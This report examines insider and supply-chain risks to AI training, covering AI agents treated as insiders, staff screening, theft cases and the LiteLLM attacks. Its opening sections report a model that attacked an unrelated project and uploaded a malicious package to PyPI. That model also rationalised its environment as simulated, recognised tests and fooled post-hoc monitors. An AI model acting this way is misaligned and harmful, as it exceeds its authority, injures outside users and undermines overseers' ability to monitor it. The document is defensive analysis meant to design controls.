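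Mythos 5 often gave worthless reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the repository, but many human programmers have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the errors they catalogued always favoured carrying on with the task. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its work, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

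They also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether other models would attack an unrelated project. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
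| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because of obstacles and may go further when there are fewer of them. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate could be higher. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret.

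The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, and the researchers could not determine how much.

Anthropic studied the same transcripts, and its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the figure of nine runs out of 43. Constantin quotes the paper's verdict, "a serious failure of alignment". Deutscher reports that Anthropic's hypothesis is a kind of "momentum", in which the model's summaries and earlier actions implied that someone had already approved its course of action. This fits well with AISI's explanation, since a model that reasons badly in favour of its task will write a misleading summary and then treat it as permission. An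 agent's own notes should therefore never count as authorisation.

### Bans, disclosure and invitation-only projects

Open-source projects had begun to restrict AI-written contributions well before July, mostly because they received so many poor ones. In February 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers turn off pull requests entirely or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has already given access.

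Some projects ban AI-written work. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, did so in April 2024. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, followed in 2025 because contributors must certify that they have the legal right to submit their code, and its maintainers doubted that anyone could certify this for a model's output. A ban is hard to enforce because reviewers often cannot tell who or what wrote a patch. The project loses help from honest people, and the ban does little against an attacker, who will not mention using AI.

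Disclosure rules are more common among projects that want help from AI. Fedora's 2025 policy allows AI assistance, but contributors are asked to disclose substantial use and are fully responsible for what they submit. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line. It forbids agents to add the sign-off line, since only a person can certify the right to submit code. These rules also depend on honesty, but they are still worth having because an honest contributor only has to add one line of text, and the project gains a clear reason to remove anyone who lied. They also follow Przymus and Durieux's suggestion, made after the xz backdoor, that automated work should not build a person's reputation.

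Invitation-only projects rely less on contributors' honesty. A project can use Vouch to close pull requests from strangers, or refuse all outside pull requests, as Flue and tldraw do. Either policy would have blocked Mythos 5's pull request, but not the text it left for coding assistants, because a maintainer's own agent may read bug reports and comments from anyone. An agent that reads strangers' messages should therefore not have permission to merge changes or publish releases.

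A small AI project would probably do best to accept AI-written patches if contributors disclose them, limit each newcomer to one or two open pull requests, and reserve data filters, training code and releases for people the maintainers know. Newcomers would wait longer for a review, but they could still become trusted contributors.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies cannot keep agents out in this way, since their own staff use them. Infobae reported that Anthropic, in an October 2026 securities filing, said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so models will do much of the reviewing too.

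Some evidence about such agents is reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and confirmed no case of sabotage of safety research, though some models refused parts of the work. But the study appeared in April, before Mythos 5, and tested for sabotage of the employer's research. The July agent harmed outsiders' interests while trying to complete its assigned task.

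Anthropic examined four other, similar incidents from its own tests, in which Claude models reached real systems after an outside partner left internet access open by mistake. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. PyPI has no maintainer who approves each new package, so no one could refuse it as the GitHub maintainer had.

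Companies can check a model before giving it access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it allowed wider internal use of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as an agent. The paper argues for releasing such models in stages and authorising them repeatedly. Even in a day, a company can run thousands of tests. The stronger argument for repeated authorisation is that problems may appear only in long tasks, as they did in July.

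### Five controls for an agent with access

Every change should have one named person responsible for it, because penalties do not deter an AI agent. That person should be able to explain the change, say how they tested it, and deal with any later faults. The rule fails if they approve changes without understanding them. An engineer responsible for 200 changes a day cannot have understood them all, so a team should limit how many changes to important files one person can take on each day, even though this will delay some work.

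Each agent needs its own credentials (the passwords or keys that give it access), and these should expire when the task ends. If an agent uses an engineer's login, nobody can tell afterwards which of them made a change. Separate credentials also let the security team cut off one agent without locking out the engineer. In AISI's test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, which is a good reason to clear everything between tasks.

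An agent's permissions should cover only its task. An agent fixing a data loader needs to edit a copy of that code, run its tests and propose the result. It does not need access to the open internet or write access to stored checkpoints. Clear instructions help. When Anthropic replayed an incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. But Mythos 5 stopped attacking in its PyPI replays only after unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, so the network has to enforce the limits. The agent also needs a way to abandon its task. In another incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

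Logs should record every command and network connection, and be stored where the agent cannot edit them. The model's written reasoning is also useful, but a monitor should not trust it. Anthropic tested monitors that read this reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack, because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught these behaviours reliably. Live monitoring will sometimes stop harmless work, so somebody has to be available to release it.

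Finally, no agent should approve its own work or that of another copy of the same model or a closely related model. Two-person review is pointless if an agent can start a second agent and ask it to agree. An engineer who directs an agent is in effect an author of its change, so if the change affects training, a different person should approve it. This control will be the most burdensome of the five at a company where agents write nearly everything, and it is practical only if the company limits it to the files that matter most.

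### How far an agent resembles an insider

Treating agents as insiders is practical because companies already know how to limit access, keep logs and require a second approval, none of which depends on knowing what the insider intends. It also corrects the mistake of regarding an agent as a mere tool and letting it inherit all of its user's permissions. Checks that depend on a person's history or fears work much less well for agents.

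| Check on a human insider | What it becomes for an agent |
|---|---|
| Background check | Meaningless, since a new model has no past; the company can test that exact version instead |
| Questions about values | Weak: Mythos 5 called the attack harmful when asked, and carried on when left to work |
| Good conduct over time | Some evidence, but only about that version and that kind of task |
| Threat of dismissal or prosecution | Affects only the person who answers for the agent |
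| Monitoring at work | Can cover every action, and written reasoning too |
| Second reviewer | Useful only if the reviewer does not share the author's flaws |

AI agents differ most from human insiders in that many of them can be copies of the same model. If one of a company's thousand engineers is disloyal, the others may notice. A thousand copies of a model share its flaws, and the same situation could trigger those flaws in many copies on the same day. Using models from two developers reduces this risk, though Järviniemi and colleagues found similar faults in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

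Agents are also easier to study than people because they can be copied. In its main experiment, AISI returned Mythos 5 to the moment before the attack 225 times, changing the information it had and observing what it did, which would have been impossible with Jia Tan. A company can run similar tests on its own agents, using tasks from its own training code, including some with no permitted solution. It should repeat the tests on every new version before giving it the old version's access, because even a small version change can alter behaviour greatly. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The newest models may recognise such tests, so a good result justifies somewhat wider permissions but not the removal of the other controls.

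## Screening and monitoring staff at AI companies

An AI company knows much more about its engineers than Lasse Collin knew about Jia Tan. It checks an identity document before the first day of work and pays wages into a bank account in the same name. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and work on computers that the company owns and can monitor. The company can also tell the police where to find an employee who breaks the law.

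An AI company lacks some protections that xz had. Only colleagues can read a company's private training code, whereas anyone could read the changes to xz. Andres Freund, who found the xz backdoor, had no role in the project. Users who no longer trust an open-source project's maintainers can also fork it, which means copying the code and carrying on under new maintainers. An engineer who distrusts the people in charge of a training run can object or resign, but cannot lawfully take the model elsewhere.

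Most of the rules for admitting contributors also apply to employees. A company can grant access to data filters separately from access to training code, restart the waiting period with each new permission, and let unused access expire. Judging people by reputation works poorly, because a new hire's work for earlier employers is mostly secret and the company has to rely on interviews and references.

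Openness is the hardest open-source lesson for AI companies to adopt. Security departments favour "need to know", the principle that people should see only the information their work requires. This protects secrets but leaves fewer colleagues who might notice a strange change. A company can ease this conflict by separating read access from write access. Everyone on the training teams could read the training code's change history, while few could change the code and hardly anyone could copy the weights. Data filters should be an exception, because reading them is enough to help an attacker.

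### The ByteDance, Google and OpenAI cases

The best-known allegation that an employee damaged a training run comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance claims, according to the news site TechNode, that a doctoral intern tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and told his university. He repeatedly denied it, and the company sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Mo and Goh, writing for Reuters, cite an account of an internal memo that accused him of manipulating code and making unauthorised modifications. None of these reports explains how ByteDance traced the changes to him.

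Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, traces the $10 million damage figure to social media posts. Some posts also claimed that the intern had sat in meetings about the faults "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance called the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated" and said he had not affected its commercial projects or large models.

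Linwei Ding's case has gone furthest through the courts. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he moved over 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. During this time he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company.

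The 2024 indictment describes how he avoided notice. He pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. A colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China. Google questioned him in early December 2023 about some newer uploads, and he said he had wanted a record of his own work. The company found the earlier, much larger transfers only at the end of that month, after learning he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive.

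In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding was sentenced to one year in prison, minus a day (Miller, 2026). He is appealing. His lawyers had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

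The OpenAI case has not reached trial. On 30 September 2026 the company found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer. The complaint alleges that office cameras filmed him near the room about six times in September, though he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

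Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to a single charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The complaint gave no motive. Prosecutors have stressed his ties to Saudi Arabia. The judge at first held him as a flight risk but released him on bail on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors also say they found dozens of recordings from throughout September on his personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. If so, the recording went on for weeks before anyone noticed. Jury selection begins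 on 20 January 2027.

In both American cases, investigators suspected that a foreign government was involved but have so far failed to persuade a judge. The evidence that held up, or at least led to a charge, concerned conduct, specifically uploads to a private account and visits to a room. Google and OpenAI could gather this evidence because they controlled the laptops and the building, an advantage Collin never had. But Google did not discover Ding's transfers until about 19 months after they began.

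### Workers hired under false identities

North Korea has placed thousands of remote technology workers in foreign companies, mainly to earn money for its government. The workers use false names and often the stolen identity of a real American. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so that the worker can control it from abroad while appearing to be in the country. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for running a "laptop farm", where she kept laptops for these workers. The scheme involved more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million.

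In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff in security, published an account of hiring one of these workers. Its recruiters held four video interviews and compared the candidate's face with the photograph on the application, which somebody had altered with AI. The background check found nothing because the worker was using the stolen identity of a real person with a clean record. KnowBe4 caught the worker only because its security team noticed malware on the new laptop soon after it was switched on. The team cut off the laptop's access within half an hour.

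Skill tests offer little protection either. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to pass interviews and then do the job, and that some could barely program without it. Debian's practice of meeting people in person would work better here than a commercial background check. A company can ask every new employee to collect their laptop in person and show their identity document to someone who interviewed them. This costs a plane ticket for a remote worker. It deters schemes that depend on nobody travelling, but not an agency willing to send an officer with false papers. Companies should apply the same check to contractors, including the outside suppliers who write training data.

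### Before, during and after employment

Specialists call staff screening and monitoring "personnel security". RUSI's commentary adds "foundations", such as governance and risk management, to the measures taken before and after trusting someone. The end of employment deserves separate attention, because Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. The commentary also warns that many common practices in this field have little solid evidence behind them, so a company should be wary of vendors who quote confident figures for their screening products.

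Screening before employment can confirm who someone is, where they have worked and whether they own a competing business. It could not have caught Ding when he was hired in 2019, because his thefts began three years later. A short check each time someone moves into a role with access to weights, data filters or releases is therefore more useful than one long check at hiring. The check can include a question about outside jobs and investments. A dishonest person will lie, but the lie gives the company grounds to act later without having to prove theft.

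Once a company hires someone, its main tool is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its current task requires. An engineer who only needs to read a checkpoint should not be able to overwrite it. Engineers can request extra access for a few days at a time, and the system can revoke it automatically. AI agents need the same limits.

As with agents, staff should not be able to edit the logs of their own actions, and somebody has to review those logs. The most useful alert against sabotage like that alleged at ByteDance would fire when the code a training job is running differs from the version reviewers approved. To guard against theft like Ding's, the company should monitor what leaves its network, including through ordinary programs such as notes and email.

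Colleagues notice things that software misses. The person who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it a harmless favour. Staff need someone outside their line of management whom they can ask about such requests, and who won't treat every question as an accusation. Companies can also remove some motives for misconduct. If the ByteDance allegation is true, the dispute began over resources, and a fair way to appeal decisions about resources is inexpensive compared with a spoiled training run.

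When someone leaves, the company should close all their accounts that day, replace any shared passwords, collect their devices and review their file transfers from the previous three months. Someone who gives long notice can keep doing work that does not affect a model. The company should take the same steps when someone changes teams, because otherwise the longest-serving staff accumulate old access rights.

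The table compares these controls across the cases, assuming for the sake of argument that the ByteDance and OpenAI allegations are true.

| Control | ByteDance intern | Ding at Google | OpenAI engineer | Worker with a stolen identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records check at hiring | Probably useless | Useless: thefts began later | Probably useless | Passes |
| Identity check in person | Useless | Useless | Useless | Strong |
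| Second approval for code in running jobs | Strong | Useless | Useless | Some help |
| Watching for unusual uploads | Useless | Strong | Useless | Some help |
| Locked rooms and searches for devices | Useless | Useless | Strong | Useless |
| Review of transfers on leaving | Little help | Strong, but late | Little help | Some help |

### What RAND and the AI companies ask for

The most widely used reference for protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the intelligence services of leading states, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority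 operations. The paper's list of attack methods includes bribing staff, blackmailing them and planting job candidates.

For staff, it recommends cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights, keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems, and running an insider-threat programme, in which a standing team looks for signs of misuse and investigates them. Placing insiders at level 3 makes sense if they act alone. An employee backed by an intelligence service has better tools and advice, so a company that meets only level 3 should not expect to stop that person.

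Banerjee and Aarne note that companies have not fully implemented RAND's framework and that nobody has written an equivalent for integrity. This gap matters for staffing because the people who can copy the weights are not always the people who can change what the model learns. A company could count both groups. The second group would include anyone who can edit a data filter, reward code or a stored checkpoint. It is probably the larger group at many companies.

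Some companies have published their own descriptions of parts of their rules. In 2024, OpenAI described an internal service called AccessManager, which sends requests for sensitive access to designated approvers, can require more than one approval, and lets access expire. When Anthropic moved to a stricter security standard in May 2025, it said that access to model weights needed two people's authorisation and that staff computers would run only approved programs. Anthropic expressly excluded sophisticated insiders, such as people with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights, from the threats the standard was meant to stop. This disclosure is more useful to a reader than a general promise to manage insider risk, because it identifies whom the controls do not cover. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend stronger security as models become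 more capable.

### Screening 3,000 people to find three

Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, three of whom are hostile, and it screens everyone. The screen flags 90% of hostile people and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, which would be very good for a test of intentions. The share of flagged people who are hostile is

(3 × 0.90) / (3 × 0.90 + 2,997 × 0.05) = 2.7 / 152.6 ≈ 1.8%

The company now has a list of about 153 people, of whom 150 are honest. If each person takes two days to investigate, one investigator would need more than a working year to finish the list. There is also a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one hostile employee is not on the list.

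Lowering the rate of false alarms helps more than catching a larger share of the hostile staff.

| Honest staff wrongly flagged | Honest people on the list | Hostile people on the list | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 2.7 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 30 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 2.7 | 47% |

Setting the threshold to flag fewer honest people also lets more hostile people through. The US National Research Council gave a similar example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, the same proportion. A lie detector set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest people. One set to fail only about 40 honest people would catch two spies and clear eight.

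A second screen of the same quality would cut the list of 153 to about ten people, two or three of them hostile, but only if its errors were independent of the first screen's. They will not be if both screens look at the same facts, such as foreign travel or debts. The follow-up should therefore use different evidence, and the best available is usually the record of what the person has done with their access. If a screen were repeated every year and its errors were independent from year to year, about 680 honest staff would come under suspicion at least once in five years.

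A company can limit access without guessing who is hostile. If only 60 of the 3,000 staff can change a training run, and hostile people are no more likely than other staff to be among them, the expected number of hostile people in that group is 0.06. That assumption is optimistic because a patient insider will try to join that group, but 60 people are few enough to check properly and to monitor without searching everyone's messages.

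### What screening does to honest staff

Most of the 153 people on that list have done nothing wrong, but they can still lose a promotion or their team's trust if the company investigates them. The company should ask a flagged person for an explanation before imposing any penalty. It can also set a deadline for each inquiry and delete the file when it finds nothing. If it needs to suspend someone's write access in the meantime, it should not tell colleagues why.

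False alarms can also fall much more heavily on one group. Suppose 900 of the 3,000 staff have close family abroad, and the screen treats this as a risk, wrongly flagging 12% of them and 2% of everyone else. The overall false alarm rate is still 5%, but that group, which makes up 30% of the staff, accounts for 108 of the 150 false alarms, or 72%.

The US Justice Department tried something similar on a national scale with its China Initiative, which began in 2018 and aimed to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. In 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants, 88% of them of Chinese heritage, and found that only about a quarter had been convicted. The department ended the programme in 2022, conceding that it had created a perception of bias. US law also largely forbids employers from choosing staff by national origin.

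Foreign governments pressure people whose relatives live within their reach, so family ties are relevant. A company can treat employees with such ties as possible targets. It can tell all staff whom to call if someone threatens their family or offers them money, and promise that they will not lose their job for calling. Screening by nationality would discourage such calls, and it would not have helped ByteDance, a Chinese company that accused a student at a Chinese university.

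Monitoring can also frighten people who want to report wrongdoing. An alert that an engineer has sent confidential files outside the company does not show whether the recipient is a competitor or a regulator. In 2024, journalists exposed terms in OpenAI's exit agreements under which departing staff could have lost their shares for criticising the company, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Current and former employees of several AI companies then published an open letter asking for anonymous ways to raise concerns. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, forbids large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers and requires an anonymous internal channel. Such a channel works only if the security team cannot read it. A company can also require a lawyer outside the security team to approve any search of an employee's contacts with regulators. Some thieves will pose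 as whistleblowers to exploit these protections, but the company can still restrict which files employees can copy.

### Executives and outside auditors

Ordinary vetting does not cover a company's senior leaders, and nobody screened the founders when they started it. Anthony Levandowski was a senior engineer in Google's self-driving car programme before he became an executive at Uber. He pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Waymo, which grew out of the Google programme, said it became more suspicious after a supplier accidentally copied it into an email showing an Uber circuit board that resembled its own. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in 2021. The threat of prosecution may therefore deter senior people with powerful friends less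 than it deters an engineer.

Unlike Levandowski, who took files, an executive who wanted a model to favour them would have to get a change past the engineers. A company can make that harder by giving executives no write access to training code, data or weights, so that they have to ask someone else to make the change and leave a record. Any override should need approval from someone the executive cannot dismiss, such as an independent board member. The server has to enforce these controls, as the circumvented review at xAI shows. Engineers also need to be able to report directly to the board if they are told to skip a review.

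Outside auditors could check whether such rules work. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September, so their effect depends partly on how much the auditors may examine and publish.

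Financial auditing offers a useful precedent. After the energy company Enron collapsed, a 2002 US law moved the power to hire a listed company's auditor from its managers to a committee of independent directors. An AI company's auditor will likewise find it hard to report on a chief executive who can replace the auditor. The auditor also needs direct access to the server's records, since a summary from management could leave out important overrides. The auditor could select 50 changes to training code at random, add every emergency override from the same period, and check who requested and approved each one. With the board's consent, an executive could also ask an engineer to skip a review, to see whether the engineer refuses and whether the system would have allowed it.

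An audit of this kind examines controls, so it would probably not find a secret loyalty already in a model's weights. The auditors also become insiders. If several of the six companies hire the same firm, its staff will know the weak points of all those companies, so they need in-person identity checks and read-only access that ends with the audit.

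## Securing the dependencies, build systems and credentials behind training code

Even if an engineer is honest and carefully screened, an attacker can steal their login or tamper with a program that the build pipeline downloads and runs. Attackers did both to LiteLLM in 2026, and nobody has reported that an insider helped them.

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs call more than a hundred AI models through one interface. Companies also run it as a gateway, a server that holds their keys for those models. An intruder on the server gets the keys to every model account behind it, as a Korean forum post, PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), points out.

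### March 2026: from a security scanner to LiteLLM and Mercor

The March attack began at a different company, Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, a free program that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines. According to Aqua Security's timeline, attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's pipeline in late February and took a privileged access token. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password, and anyone with a copy can use it.

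On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but the replacement took a few days and the team did not cancel all the old ones at once. Mondoo, a security company, explains that an attacker with an old token that still worked could have used it to read the new secrets as the team created them.

On 19 March, the attackers struck again, using Trivy's release automation to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of an add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. A tag is a label that points to a commit, and anyone with enough access can point it to a different one. Projects that asked for a version they had used for months therefore received the attackers' code. ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) documents that the attackers put other developers' names on their forged commits.

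LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that exposed the project to a malicious version of Trivy. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, that environment permanently held the credentials for publishing releases, and the pipeline did not fix which version of Trivy it installed. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes the pipeline installing the malicious version automatically because the version was not fixed.

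Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* casts some doubt on that route. Its researchers read the pipeline's logs and found that every run they sampled from 19 to 24 March had installed the clean version, 0.69.3. They suspect that a developer or another job downloaded the bad version directly, but could not confirm it. Whatever the route, the scanning job could access more than 230 secrets, including credentials for publishing Python packages on PyPI, which a vulnerability scanner does not need.

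On 24 March a group calling itself TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline, and soon followed it with 1.82.8. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough for the code to run. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to an address resembling LiteLLM's. According to PyPI's incident report, the attackers did the same to Telnyx, another Python package.

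A bug exposed the attack, much as slow logins had exposed the xz backdoor. Each Python process that the malware started ran the malware again, until one user's computer ran out of memory, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. By then the attackers also controlled a LiteLLM maintainer's GitHub account. Boost Security found that they used it to close a researcher's public warning 61 minutes after it was posted. They then buried the warning under comments such as "Thanks, that helped!" from 123 accounts. Of those accounts, 42% were more than six years old, and many seem to belong to real developers whose logins the group had stolen. An account's age is therefore weak evidence that its owner is using it.

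LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. lilMONSTER, a security consultancy that cites PyPI's report, puts it at two and a half hours and reports more than 119,000 downloads of the LiteLLM and Telnyx packages combined. The longer figure is more plausible because the public warning went up 69 minutes after the first upload. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* says researchers' estimates of the damage vary considerably. Many victims had not chosen to install LiteLLM. SOCRadar lists other tools that could install it automatically, including MLflow, which researchers use to track machine learning experiments.

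Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to write and check training data for AI laboratories, confirmed a week later that the attack had affected it. An extortion group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data, and Meta paused its work with the company. A supplier like Mercor can hold a laboratory's private post-training data. Vetting every one of Mercor's experts would not have prevented this breach.

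### October 2026: one attacker as two engineers

LiteLLM responded to the March attack with most of the standard remedies. It separated the stages of its pipeline, began moving to short-lived publishing credentials and started signing its releases. Seven months later, according to LiteLLM's incident page, that pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system that let AI agents open pull requests. The team quickly overwrote the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

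On 10 October an attacker used the leaked master key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's powers. Separate credentials for each agent are meant to prevent this. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), within about two minutes that evening the attacker ran jobs on temporary branches that copied two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those jobs.

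The attacker returned on 21 October and tried to make the release system take its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". The release system had strict rules about who could approve a change, and the attacker could not get approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to override the rules and push the change.

LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker preferred to use two ordinary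 identities because changing the rule would have left more noticeable records.

PyPI published the package at 11:39 UTC. An outside researcher reported it at 12:06, LiteLLM's staff noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. The container images, ready-to-run copies of the gateway, stayed up until 14:20 because the staff who could remove them were asleep. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP over the earlier campaign, but LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

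### One release, from its ingredients to the upload

A hypothetical library called Batchfeed feeds examples to training programs. Three volunteers maintain it, a large laboratory uses it, and version 3.2 is nearly ready.

The maintainers begin by pinning every outside program that the build uses, including the dependencies of its dependencies, which means recording its exact version number and the hash of its file. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide on Mozilla.ai's blog, explains how to make Python's installer refuse any file whose hash does not match. For add-ons on GitHub, the maintainers pin the hash of a commit rather than a tag, because an attacker can move a tag. Pinning ensures that the build uses the same file as before, but it does not protect against a file that was already harmful when they chose it.

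Checking a dependency's hash matters even when its version number is fixed, because a release can gain new files after it is published. Someone with a stolen publishing token could once add a file to an old, trusted release on PyPI. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post that Willison (2026) quotes. Newer releases can still gain files, but a hash check rejects any file that doesn't match the recorded hash.

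Pinning also protects the laboratory that installs the result. Suppose it has 200 automated jobs, each of which installs the newest LiteLLM once a day at a random time. The October version was available on PyPI for 104 minutes, so the expected number of infected jobs is

200 × 104 / 1,440 ≈ 14

If the laboratory instead pins the version and updates it for all jobs at one random moment each week, its chance of picking up the bad release is 104 / 10,080, or about 1%. It can do better by waiting a week before adopting any new version, because other people will usually have found a crude attack by then. Dholakia and Jaff planned a delay of this kind. A week would not have been long enough for xz, whose backdoor stayed hidden for 34 days after its first release. Urgent security fixes cannot wait a week, so someone must be able to approve exceptions.

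Removing a dependency is better than pinning it to one version. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM works with Mistral's models but was unaffected because it connects to them directly over the web, without installing the package.

Each Batchfeed maintainer logs in with a hardware security key, a small device that answers a challenge from the website. The answer works only for the website's real address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse. The key shows that someone holding it was present at login, but the website then leaves a token on the computer, and a thief who copies the token does not need the key. The GitHub tokens in the October attack were of this kind, and Jensen and Wang note that GitHub did not require a second factor again from their holder, even before sensitive actions. Batchfeed's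 maintainers therefore also require someone to touch a security key for every release.

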